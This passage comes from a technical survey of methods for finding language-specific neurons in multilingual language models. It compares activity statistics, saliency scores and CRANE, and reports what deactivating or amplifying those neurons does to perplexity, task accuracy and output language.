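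The researchers also compared the four most common multi-language sets with the corresponding sets from Zhang and colleagues' method. Their own method used 465 neurons, compared with 1,329 for Zhang and colleagues', and the harm per neuron was about seven times as large. This figure is an average over all four sets, although the paper's introduction links it to Chinese and Japanese. The other sets were less important for most of their languages. For example, patching the 129 neurons shared by French and Spanish had little effect, since both languages have many more neurons of their own.

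Most single-language neurons in Llama 3.1 are near the output, with 73% in the last six of 32 layers and 4% in the first four. Multi-language neurons are also rare in the early layers, and a quarter of them are in the last layer.

### Effects on answering questions

A model can predict text less well without getting worse at a task, so the study also measured accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, and MGSM, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the average fall in Llama 3.1's accuracy, in percentage points, after mean-patching each language's neurons.

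| Neurons selected by | Belebele, target language | Belebele, other languages | MGSM, target language | MGSM, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.22 | −0.02 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Distribution overlap | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |

In SmolLM3, intervening on the single-language neurons lowered accuracy in the target language by 5.56 points on Belebele and 7.76 on MGSM, compared with 2.46 and 3.60 for LAPE's neurons. These drops are well beyond chance but modest compared with the rise in perplexity. Llama 3.1 started at 47.0% on Belebele, where guessing gives 25%, and lost a little over a fifth of that advantage.

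English accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two methods on Llama 3.1's maths results. Patching the English neurons lowered the score by 12.0 points with the new method and 0.4 with LAPE. Without English, the average drops are 8.8 and 8.6 points, although LAPE used almost twice as many neurons. On Chinese, where the single-language set has only 27 neurons, LAPE's selection had a much larger effect on both tests.

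### Gate activation or gate-up product

All these results use the gate activation, but the block passes on the gate-up product. In Llama 3.1, the share of positive gate activations ranges from 16% to 48% across layers. The share of positive products is within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in every layer.

A simple model explains the second figure. The gate-up product is positive when the gate activation and the entry it is multiplied by have the same sign. If that entry is positive half the time regardless of the gate activation, the product is also positive half the time. Neuron A's gate activation is positive on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language. Under this model, its product would be positive on 50% of tokens in every language, and its LAPE would rise from 0.72 to the maximum of 1.39.

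The product's distribution would still differ between languages. The product would often be large on French, with either sign, and usually close to zero on the other languages. The overlap coefficient reflects this difference in spread, which the sign does not show.

The researchers repeated the selection with products in place of gate activations. The table gives the ratio of harm in the target language to harm in the other languages for Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia text.

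| Selected on | Patched at | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues | Distribution overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate activation | Gate activation | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Product | Gate activation | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| Product | Product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |

Selecting on the product reduced selectivity by 80% for LAPE and 89% for Zhang and colleagues' score, but by only 29% for the new method. The harm in other languages is often only a few thousandths, so small changes in it can alter these ratios greatly, but the drops for the two entropy scores are too large for that to be the likely cause. The drops also appeared in SmolLM3 and on a second set of texts.

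Patching the product reduced the ratio further for nearly every selection. A neuron's average product differs between languages only about a quarter as much as its average gate activation, so replacing the product with another language's average changes less. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* lists this as a limitation, along with having tested only gated models that use Swish. A plain ReLU block has no gate-up product and its activations are never negative, so the method could use only how often and how strongly a neuron is active.

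## Saliency scores aggregated over a dataset

LAPE, the overlap coefficient and the other scores so far depend only on when and how strongly a neuron is active, not on its output vector. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of French tokens and on no others, but every entry of its output vector is zero. Its LAPE is zero, so the procedure would select it as a French neuron, even though deactivating it would not change the model's output.

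A saliency score estimates how much a neuron contributed to a number that the model produces. The researcher chooses this number, which could be the probability of the correct next word. A neuron that has no effect on it has a saliency of zero on every token. Computing the scores requires no concept labels. The researcher uses labels only when aggregating the scores, for example by averaging them over French texts and comparing the result with the average for other languages.

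### Three estimates of a contribution

The most direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to deactivate the neuron. If $y(a)$ is the output when the neuron has activation $a$, its contribution is $y(a) - y(0)$. But this requires running the model separately for every neuron, or about 352,000 times per text in the smallest LLaMA-2. Saliency scores estimate every neuron's contribution at once.

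The cheapest estimate is gradient times activation:

$$s = a\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial y/\partial a$ is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. If that rate stayed constant as the activation fell to zero, deactivating the neuron would lower the output by exactly $s$. In general, $s$ is a first-order Taylor estimate of this decrease, because it treats the output as linear in the activation.

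Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the way from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activation:

$$s = (a - a')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

If only this neuron changes, the result is exactly $y(a) - y(a')$. With a baseline of zero, this is the effect of deactivating the neuron. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points, which introduces a small error.

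Suppose the output is $\min(1, b)$, where $b$ is the neuron's activation, and $b = 2$. The output is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation is also 0. But deactivating the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 1, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5, which is multiplied by the activation of 2. Probabilities behave similarly, since a probability close to 1 can hardly rise.

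The third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output's value and distributes it backwards through the network. For a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}$, the simplest rule gives neuron $j$ the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of the sum $z_k$. If two neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2 with relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1. The total is still 2, and the rules aim to conserve this total from layer to layer. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, because a sum close to zero would otherwise produce enormous relevances. Other operations need rules of their own. For $\min(1, b)$, a rule that passes relevance through unchanged would give the neuron 1, but a different rule could give another value.

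Saliency also avoids the choice between the gate activation and the gate-up product in a gated block, which strongly affected the activity scores. The gradient for the gate activation already includes the $W_{\text{up}}$ output that multiplies it. If that output is held fixed, gradient times activation gives the same score for both, as does integrated gradients from zero.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, an influential early example, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons linked to facts. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used the probability of the correct answer as the output. For each sentence, they computed integrated gradients from zero and kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the maximum. Some of these neurons might respond to the sentence's grammar rather than the fact, so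 the researchers tried several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons shared by most of the wordings.

Dai et al. (2022) tested 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" for each, out of 36,864 neurons in the model. The number is small partly because they adjusted the share of a fact's wordings in which a neuron had to score highly until the average for each relation was between two and five. Deactivating a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

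For comparison, Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activation itself as the score. Deactivating the neurons selected this way lowered the probability by only 1.5%. These neurons were active on almost any text, with an average activation of 2.47 on texts about the fact and 2.24 on random texts. Selecting neurons by the difference between these means would have excluded them, so the comparison shows a weakness of raw activation, not of activity statistics in general.

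The deactivation test also partly repeats the selection, since integrated gradients from zero is itself an estimate of what deactivation does. Texts from the web provide more independent evidence. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.02 on texts selected only for mentioning the first. (The researchers hid the answer in the first group and random words in the second.)

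Finding the neurons for a fact with nine wordings took 13.3 seconds. Changing each neuron's activation separately over the 20 steps would have required more than six million gradients, so the program almost certainly changed many neurons together. A neuron's score can then differ from the effect of deactivating that neuron alone. Suppose the output is $\min(1, b_1 + b_2)$ and both activations are 1. Deactivating either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. If both activations increase together from zero, integrated gradients gives each neuron a score of 0.5.

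Real models seem to contain pairs of knowledge neurons where deactivating one hardly affects the model's recall of a fact but deactivating both does. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. They also found them in models trained on a single language, so the pairs are not simply separate copies of a fact for each language. A neuron with no effect on its own may therefore still contribute to the output. They did not search for larger groups because the number of possible groups grows too quickly.

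Later criticism focused on the word "knowledge". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar and found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Deactivating the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words not used in the search. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", although it more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, not knowledge of grammar or facts.

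Deactivating the selected neurons also rarely changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form, overturning at most 5.2% of these choices in the grammar tests. This is compatible with the earlier results for facts, because an answer whose probability falls by 29%, from 0.90 to 0.64, is still the model's first choice.

### Dividing a translation model among languages

A common way to score a neuron for a whole language is to average its scores over many texts. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so a neuron that raises the output by 1 on half the texts and lowers it by 1 on the rest averages zero. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 instead, but no longer shows whether the neuron raised or lowered the output.

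Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, averaged absolute values. They first trained a model to translate between several languages, then computed the importance of neuron $i$ for language pair $m$:

$$\Theta^m(i) = \frac{1}{T_m}\sum_t \left|\,h_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, and $T_m$ is the number of training examples for the language pair. The formula assumes that the rest of the Taylor series is negligible. Xie and colleagues argue that this holds towards the end of training because the model uses ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines. But setting a neuron to zero can push later units past the point where the lines meet, and the estimate then fails as it did for $\min(1, b)$.

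In each layer, they treated the 90% of neurons with the highest average importance as general. They assigned each remaining neuron to every language pair for which its importance exceeded 70% of its own maximum. A neuron with importances of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 for three language pairs would go to the first two. They then continued training, setting each non-general neuron to zero for the language pairs it was not assigned to.

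The table shows the average translation quality in BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row uses the same procedure, but with the average absolute activation instead of the gradient score.

| | 8 directions among 4 languages | English into 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multilingual model | 28.87 | 36.26 |
| Allocation by gradient times activation | 30.12 | 36.58 |
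| Allocation by absolute activation | 29.89 | 36.66 |

Allocation improved translation in both experiments, but using the gradient made little difference, adding 0.23 points in the first and losing 0.08 in the second. The model continued training after the allocation and could adapt to a poor division, so these experiments do not precisely test which neurons mattered beforehand.

Xie and colleagues also randomly switched off half of the neurons specific to a language pair. Translation became much worse for that pair and only slightly worse for others. Much of this difference follows from the design, because any of these neurons that another pair didn't share were already set to zero for that other pair. The importance scores from before the neurons were divided are better evidence of a link with language, because they were similar for translation into Spanish and Portuguese but showed no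 obvious relation to those for Finnish.

### CRANE

A recent method applies relevance propagation to language neurons in a large language model. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that activity statistics confuse a neuron's preference for a language with its importance to that language. They want to find neurons whose removal harms the target language more than others. Their procedure has four steps:

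1. Run texts in each language through the model and propagate relevance back to the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Add up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text.
2. For each neuron and language, compute the kurtosis of these relevances across texts, which measures how much a distribution is dominated by rare extreme values.
3. Normalise the kurtosis within each layer and select neurons with a high value for the target language relative to the other languages.
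4. Set the selected neurons to zero and test the model in all the languages.

For a neuron with relevances $R$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Le and Li reason that a neuron necessary for a language should have more concentrated relevances in that language. But kurtosis does not measure how much a neuron contributes. A neuron with relevance 1 on half of the French texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in 100, its kurtosis is 98, and it would still be 98 if the relevance on that text were 0.001, because dividing by $\sigma^4$ removes the scale. A neuron that contributes to one French text in 100 and to half of all English texts could therefore count as French, although deactivating it would affect English far more often.

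The fourth step is a necessary check on such mistakes. To summarise its results, Le and Li introduce LangSpec-F1. Let $\Delta$ be the fall in the target language's score, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the largest fall in any other language, and $S$ the target language's original score. Improvements count as a fall of zero. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the measure is

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad Q = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

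The paper calls $P$ precision and $Q$ recall. High values are supposed to indicate selective harm, but general harm can also produce them. If three languages start with the same score and the intervention halves all three scores, then $P$, $Q$ and LangSpec-F1 are all 0.5.

Le and Li selected neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and tested it with multiple-choice questions: MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. They also tested LAPE's neurons and random ones, stating that all methods used equal numbers of neurons, but the paper does not give those numbers. In its second version, the accuracies in per cent are:

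| Deactivated neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
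| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

CRANE clearly finds neurons that affect accuracy. Averaged over all languages and selections, accuracy fell by 7.4 points when CRANE's neurons were disabled, 1.9 when random ones were and 0.1 when LAPE's were. As expected, disabling LAPE's neurons did little harm to other languages, where those neurons are mostly inactive. But it also harmed their own language less than disabling random neurons did, which is hard to reconcile with the language-specific effects that Tang and colleagues measured on text prediction.

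The evidence that CRANE's neurons are specific to a language is weaker. Deactivating the "Vietnamese" neurons also lowered English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%, almost exactly as much as deactivating the "English" ones. The two sets also had nearly identical effects on Chinese. They may share many neurons, but the paper does not report their overlap.

Le and Li define success as a larger relative loss in the target language than in the others. By this criterion, only the Vietnamese selection succeeds, lowering the Vietnamese score by 40% and the English score by 23%. The English selection lowers the English score by 23.9% and the Vietnamese score by 24.5%. The Chinese selection lowers the Chinese score by 4.5%, less than it lowers either of the other two. The Chinese selection also has a lower LangSpec-F1 than random neurons, 0.078 against 0.153, although Le and Li state that CRANE scores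 higher than both alternatives in every setting.

All three tests have four answer options, so a model that had lost all its ability and was guessing at random would still score about 25%. Its LangSpec-F1 would be 0.53 for English and 0.30 for Chinese, both well above CRANE's values. For Vietnamese it would be 0.35, so CRANE's 0.475 is the only one of the three results better than general damage could produce.

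Le and Li also deactivated the same neurons in the chat version of the model, which was trained further to answer users. They repeated the multiple-choice tests and had GPT-4o rate free-form answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for the neurons CRANE selected.

| Deactivated neurons | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test | English answers | Chinese answers | Vietnamese answers |
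|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 34.9 | 40.7 | 7.99 | 6.83 | 7.01 |
| English | 44.2 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 5.94 | 4.44 | 3.24 |
| Chinese | 46.5 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 7.57 | 6.20 | 6.19 |
| Vietnamese | 44.3 | 32.8 | 28.7 | 7.91 | 5.51 | 4.94 |

Vietnamese lost the most in every row, whichever language the neurons were selected for. In the original model, random deactivation harmed Vietnamese less on average than English or Chinese, so general fragility does not explain the result, at least in that model. The procedure seems to find neurons that are important for Vietnamese even when its target is another language. The Vietnamese selection was somewhat specific, since it left the English answers almost unchanged. The chat experiments have no random control, so they do not show how much of the harm would come from deactivating the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

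The errors could come from the relevance scores or from aggregating them with kurtosis, so these results do not show that relevance propagation is unsuitable for finding language neurons. To separate these explanations, Le and Li would have to repeat the selection with the same relevances but a different statistic, such as the difference between average absolute relevances. They list relying on kurtosis as a limitation.

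### Costs and choices

Unlike activity statistics, saliency includes information about what happens after a neuron is active. It can reject the neuron with an output vector of zero, and it can rank a rarely active neuron highly if its effect is large. The main drawback is the extra computation. Counting activations requires only a forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model on a text. Gradient times activation also requires a backward pass to compute the gradients, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that, because of this computation, researchers usually apply gradient and causal methods to whole hidden states instead of neurons.

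Integrated gradients also requires a baseline, and zero isn't always suitable. The English neurons found by distribution overlap in Llama 3.1 are on average nearly inactive on English text, so integrated gradients from zero would tend to give them low scores on that text. A baseline taken from their activations on the other languages would reveal the effect that mean-patching showed.

Chen and colleagues tried a baseline that depends on the input. They replaced one word of a query at a time with a neutral token and took the neuron's activation on the altered query as the baseline. To compare this method with that of Dai and colleagues, they suppressed or enhanced the selected neurons and divided the change in the intended fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's. They then added the ratios for the two kinds of edit. In multilingual BERT, the total rose from 3.9 to 4.0 for English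 facts and from 5.6 to 10.3 for Chinese ones. They also adapted the selection threshold to each language, which may explain part of the gain. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) adopted the method as its standard for locating knowledge neurons.

A saliency score also depends on which of the model's outputs it uses. Most models compute a score for each possible next word, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. Suppose only two words are possible and a neuron adds 2 to the logit of the correct one. If the correct word's logit is 10 higher than the other's, removing the neuron lowers the correct word's probability by only 0.0003. If it is 0.5 higher, removing the neuron lowers the probability by 0.44. A saliency score based on probabilities therefore gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, such as the second half of a common French phrase.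 Using the logit avoids this problem, but a word's logit can rise without making the word more likely if the logits of the other words rise too.

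## What happens when language-specific neurons are switched off or amplified

Saliency scores estimate how much a neuron affects the output, whereas interventions measure it. Deactivating a set of neurons tests whether the model needs them. If the model then predicts Chinese text badly, the rest of the model could not replace what those neurons contributed. Raising their activations tests whether they can cause an effect, such as a Chinese answer to a Spanish question. A set of neurons can cause an effect when amplified even if deactivating it does little harm, because other neurons may serve the same function.

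Both tests need a control, since changing thousands of neurons might harm a model whichever ones they are. The usual control is a random set of the same size, preferably from the same layers. Even with this control, deactivation isn't a fully fair test of specificity, because LAPE selects neurons that are mostly inactive on other languages' text. This partly explains the lack of harm in those languages, though not the harm in the target language.

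### Deactivation

Tang and colleagues found that deactivating a language's LAPE neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language. They saw this in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. When they raised the share of selected neurons in LLaMA-2 70B from zero to 10% and deactivated the French ones, perplexity increased strongly in French. Spanish was the only other language with a large increase.

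Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it didn't write. In a test of its own writing, LLaMA-2 70B answered general questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each row of the table gives the ratings for one language, and each column shows the results of deactivating one set of neurons.

| Questions in | None | Random | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
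|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 1.84 |

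Each language got its lowest rating when its own neurons were deactivated, and deactivating random neurons made almost no difference on average. But the effects are less selective than the perplexity results suggest. A language's rating fell by an average of 1.39 points when its own neurons were deactivated and by 0.63 when another language's were. Deactivating the Spanish neurons lowered the rating for French slightly more than for Spanish, and deactivating the Vietnamese neurons lowered the ratings for French, Spanish and Vietnamese by about a point each.

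The ratings also don't distinguish between a model that has lost some of its ability in a language and one that only fails to keep to that language. In the example that Tang and colleagues print, the model was asked in Simplified Chinese for a climber's feelings on Mount Everest. With the Chinese neurons off, it wrote its first sentence in Traditional characters, repeated it in English and then mixed Latin letters into the Chinese name of the mountain. The content was still sensible. A low rating for such an answer may reflect either problem.

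Gurgurov and colleagues put 70 English questions to Llama 3.1 8B and deactivated the neurons of one major language after another to see which language the answers would switch to. Without the English neurons, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons also deactivated, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian, and with Spanish, Italian and Portuguese gone too, they were in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Some answers stayed in English throughout. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong preference for English, but a simpler explanation is that the selected neurons may account for little of its ability in English. LAPE assigns English only 61 neurons in this model at the 1% setting and 151 at the 5% setting, and deactivating the 61 hardly affects how well the model predicts English.

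### Setting the output language

LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the activations of the question language's neurons to their average in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 0.40 to 0.99 for Indonesian, from 0.60 to 0.97 for Vietnamese and from 0.73 to 0.90 for French. They also got a fluent Chinese answer to a Spanish question by deactivating the Spanish neurons and activating the Chinese ones, although its first word was "Time".

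Kojima and colleagues fixed the 2,000 neurons selected for a language at their median values in that language, then had the model write 100 texts, each from an empty prompt. An automatic identifier classified the language of each text. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88% in the smallest XGLM and from 12% to 93% in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM. In Llama 2 7B it rose only from 15% to 36%, and French went from 2% to 7%. Using more neurons helped up to a point, but in XGLM the text began to deteriorate somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons and collapsed with still more.

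Both studies replace an activation with a fixed value. This removes the differences between tokens, which may carry information about more than the language. Gurgurov and colleagues instead add the language's average to the existing activation. Suppose a neuron's average on German is 0.8 and its activations on three tokens are 0, 0.3 and 1.2. Replacement sets all three to 0.8, while addition gives 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0.

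They compared the methods on six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", asked in 21 languages, and tried to force an answer to each question in each of the other 20 languages. The third method in the table, DiffMean, adds only the difference between the target language's average and the average of the other 20 languages. The figures are the percentages of Llama 3.1's answers that were in the intended language, using the top 5% of neurons.

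| Method | Activating the target language | Also deactivating the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the average | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Adding the difference (DiffMean) | 37.5 | 51.2 |
| Replacing with the average | 32.8 | 42.8 |

The two methods that keep the differences between tokens perform better than the others in both columns. Even the best method failed almost half the time, and it worked much better for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German than for those with less training data.

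Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report far higher success, with averages above 90%, but they measure something easier. They gave small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 unfinished sentences such as "Dublin is the capital city of" and compared the answer in the sentence's language $k$ with the same answer in the target language $l$:

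$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer in } l) - \log p(\text{answer in } k)$$

Their score is the share of sentences for which the intervention raises $\delta$ by any amount. If an intervention doubles the probability of the Chinese answer from one in a million to two in a million and leaves the English answer's probability unchanged, it counts as a success, although the model would still answer in English.

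Most of the interventions that Rahmanisa and colleagues tested raise activations, and the best one fixes each neuron at its highest sentence average in the target language. They also tried setting neurons to zero, which should steer the model away from a language. But on Indonesian sentences in Gemma 2, setting the English neurons to zero shifted the balance towards English every time, so a score of 100% for English doesn't show that amplification was responsible. One possible reason for the shift is that inactive neurons in such a model output small negative numbers, so setting them to zero raises them slightly.

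### Writing in a language and being good at it

A model can respond in German but write it badly, or write it well without answering the question. Researchers can use translation to separate these outcomes, because they can tell the model which language to use or leave the choice open.

Kojima and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to translate English sentences into "a target language". When they fixed the activations of the German neurons, the share of output in German rose from 0% to 66%, and the BLEU score rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM also produced German more often, in 38% of cases, but it did not translate the sentences. Its BLEU score stayed at zero, and its typical output was the word "Deutsch".

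When the prompt named German, Llama 2 wrote German 96% of the time without any neurons being fixed, with a BLEU score of 32.8. Fixing the German neurons as well raised the share to 99% but lowered the score to 24.4. Japanese showed the same pattern, with the BLEU score falling from 24.3 to 19.7. Fixing the neurons was therefore a fairly poor substitute for the instruction, and it made translations worse when the prompt already included the instruction. The prompt usually outweighed the neurons. When it named German, fixing another language's neurons produced that language in at most 3% of cases. The exception was Chinese, where fixing the neurons turned 96% of the requested Japanese translations into Chinese.

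Rahmanisa and colleagues repeated this comparison with LAPE neurons in six models. SeaLLMs-v3 7B had a BLEU score of 0.3 for French when the prompt didn't name the language, and amplifying the French neurons raised it to 25.0. When the prompt named French, the score was 30.5 without amplification and 29.1 with it. Across all six models and 16 languages, amplification lowered the score for a named language in 66 of 96 cases. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, amplifying the Turkish neurons raised the score from 23.6 to 28.3 even though the prompt asked for Turkish. If the model sometimes ignored that request, the gain could still come from writing in Turkish more often, but the BLEU score alone can't show whether it did.

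Amplification had little effect on tasks where the model only chooses between given answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, as a range across the six models. Include-lite tests factual and regional knowledge, XWinograd tests whether the model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and XCOPA tests whether it can choose which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect.

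| Task | Language's own neurons | Another language's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| XCOPA | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Amplifying language-specific neurons can hurt performance on a task but can't improve it much. Using a language's own neurons improved performance by up to 10% in individual languages, but the average changes were close to zero. Using another language's neurons substantially reduced performance on the two reasoning tasks.

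Tang and colleagues' ratings fit this too. Amplifying the Indonesian neurons more than doubled the share of answers in Indonesian, but the rating rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose by 37 percentage points and the rating fell from 3.70 to 3.57.

### No gain on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo

Mondal and colleagues asked whether language-specific neurons can help a model transfer a skill from English to a language with less training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while fixing the activations of the test language's neurons at a typical value, such as their average on Wikipedia text in that language. They selected one set of neurons with LAPE and another with their own percentile score.

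One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without an intervention, accuracy was 80.5% for Vietnamese in both models, 75.0% and 76.1% for Hindi, and 70.0% and 66.8% for Urdu. The largest gain from any intervention was 0.6 points, and many interventions lowered accuracy. Fixing the Hindi neurons identified by LAPE at their average value lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy by 6.3 points, and doing the same to the Vietnamese neurons identified by the percentile score lowered it by 13.1.

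The other task was XQuAD, in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the correct one, and F1, in brackets, gives partial credit for overlapping words. These are the results for LAPE's neurons:

| Model and language | No intervention | Fixed at the average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 (73.5) | 40 (72.9) | 32 (69.2) |
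| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 40 (65.5) | 23 (49.9) |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 10 (62.8) | 33 (63.2) |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 42 (76.8) | 13 (45.0) |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 35 (65.9) | 22 (51.7) |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 24 (74.0) | 14 (53.3) |

On Chinese, the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. In Mistral Nemo, fixing the neurons at their average halved the exact matches but left F1 almost unchanged, so the model still found roughly the right words but more often got their exact form or extent wrong. Fixing neurons also improved a few scores. The largest gain was on Chinese in Llama 3.1, where fixing the neurons selected by the percentile score raised exact match from 56 to 61.

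Mondal and colleagues conclude that zero is not a true off state, because setting neurons to zero did not significantly lower task performance. Their results support this for XNLI and for the neurons from the percentile score. They contradict it for LAPE's neurons on XQuAD, where exact match fell in all six cases and by 20 points on average. (For Chinese in Llama 3.1, the paper prints identical figures for zero and for the 10th percentile, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

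The researchers also trained the selected neurons further on English XNLI data. Llama 3.1 scored 80.1% to 80.2% for Vietnamese, 74.9% for Hindi and 69.8% to 70.0% for Urdu, whether they trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both. Training random neurons gave 80.1%, 74.8% and 69.8%. However, this comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The random set had only ten neurons per layer, and training the attention layers, which they did in every condition, may have been enough to learn the task. Vietnamese neurons are also mostly inactive on English text, so English examples probably taught them little.

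They attribute the lack of gains to the neurons being polysemantic. If a Hindi neuron also serves a function that the task requires, overwriting its activation removes both that function and the neuron's normal variation.

### Replies

Gurgurov and colleagues report the opposite result on the same two tasks and two models. Adding the target language's averages typically improved performance, and across all their tasks the changes were mostly neutral or modest gains of up to 10–20%. They say their study differed from the earlier one in covering more languages, adding to activations instead of replacing them, and not training the models on the task first.

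Hindi and Urdu gained in one study and not in the other, which the larger number of languages can't explain. Addition is a more likely reason, since it did best in the forcing experiment. The lack of task training may matter just as much. A model trained on the task in English has already learned what form the answer should take. An untrained model can lose points by answering in the wrong form or language, and language neurons might correct some of that without improving its grasp of the language. The gains are also not always specific to one language's neurons. Hindi and Urdu improved with almost any language's neurons, including those of unrelated languages, so only a comparison with a random set of neurons could show whether the gains have anything to do with language.

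*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* examines whether neurons shared between languages are more useful than language-specific ones. It measures the statistical dependence between the activity of neurons shared by a source and a target language and that of neurons specific to a third language, then picks the third language with the strongest dependence. The prompt names this language as a bridge, for example when translating an Arabic word into Hebrew by way of English. Over 15 language pairs, this improved word translation by 6.02% and reading comprehension by 5.25% on average.

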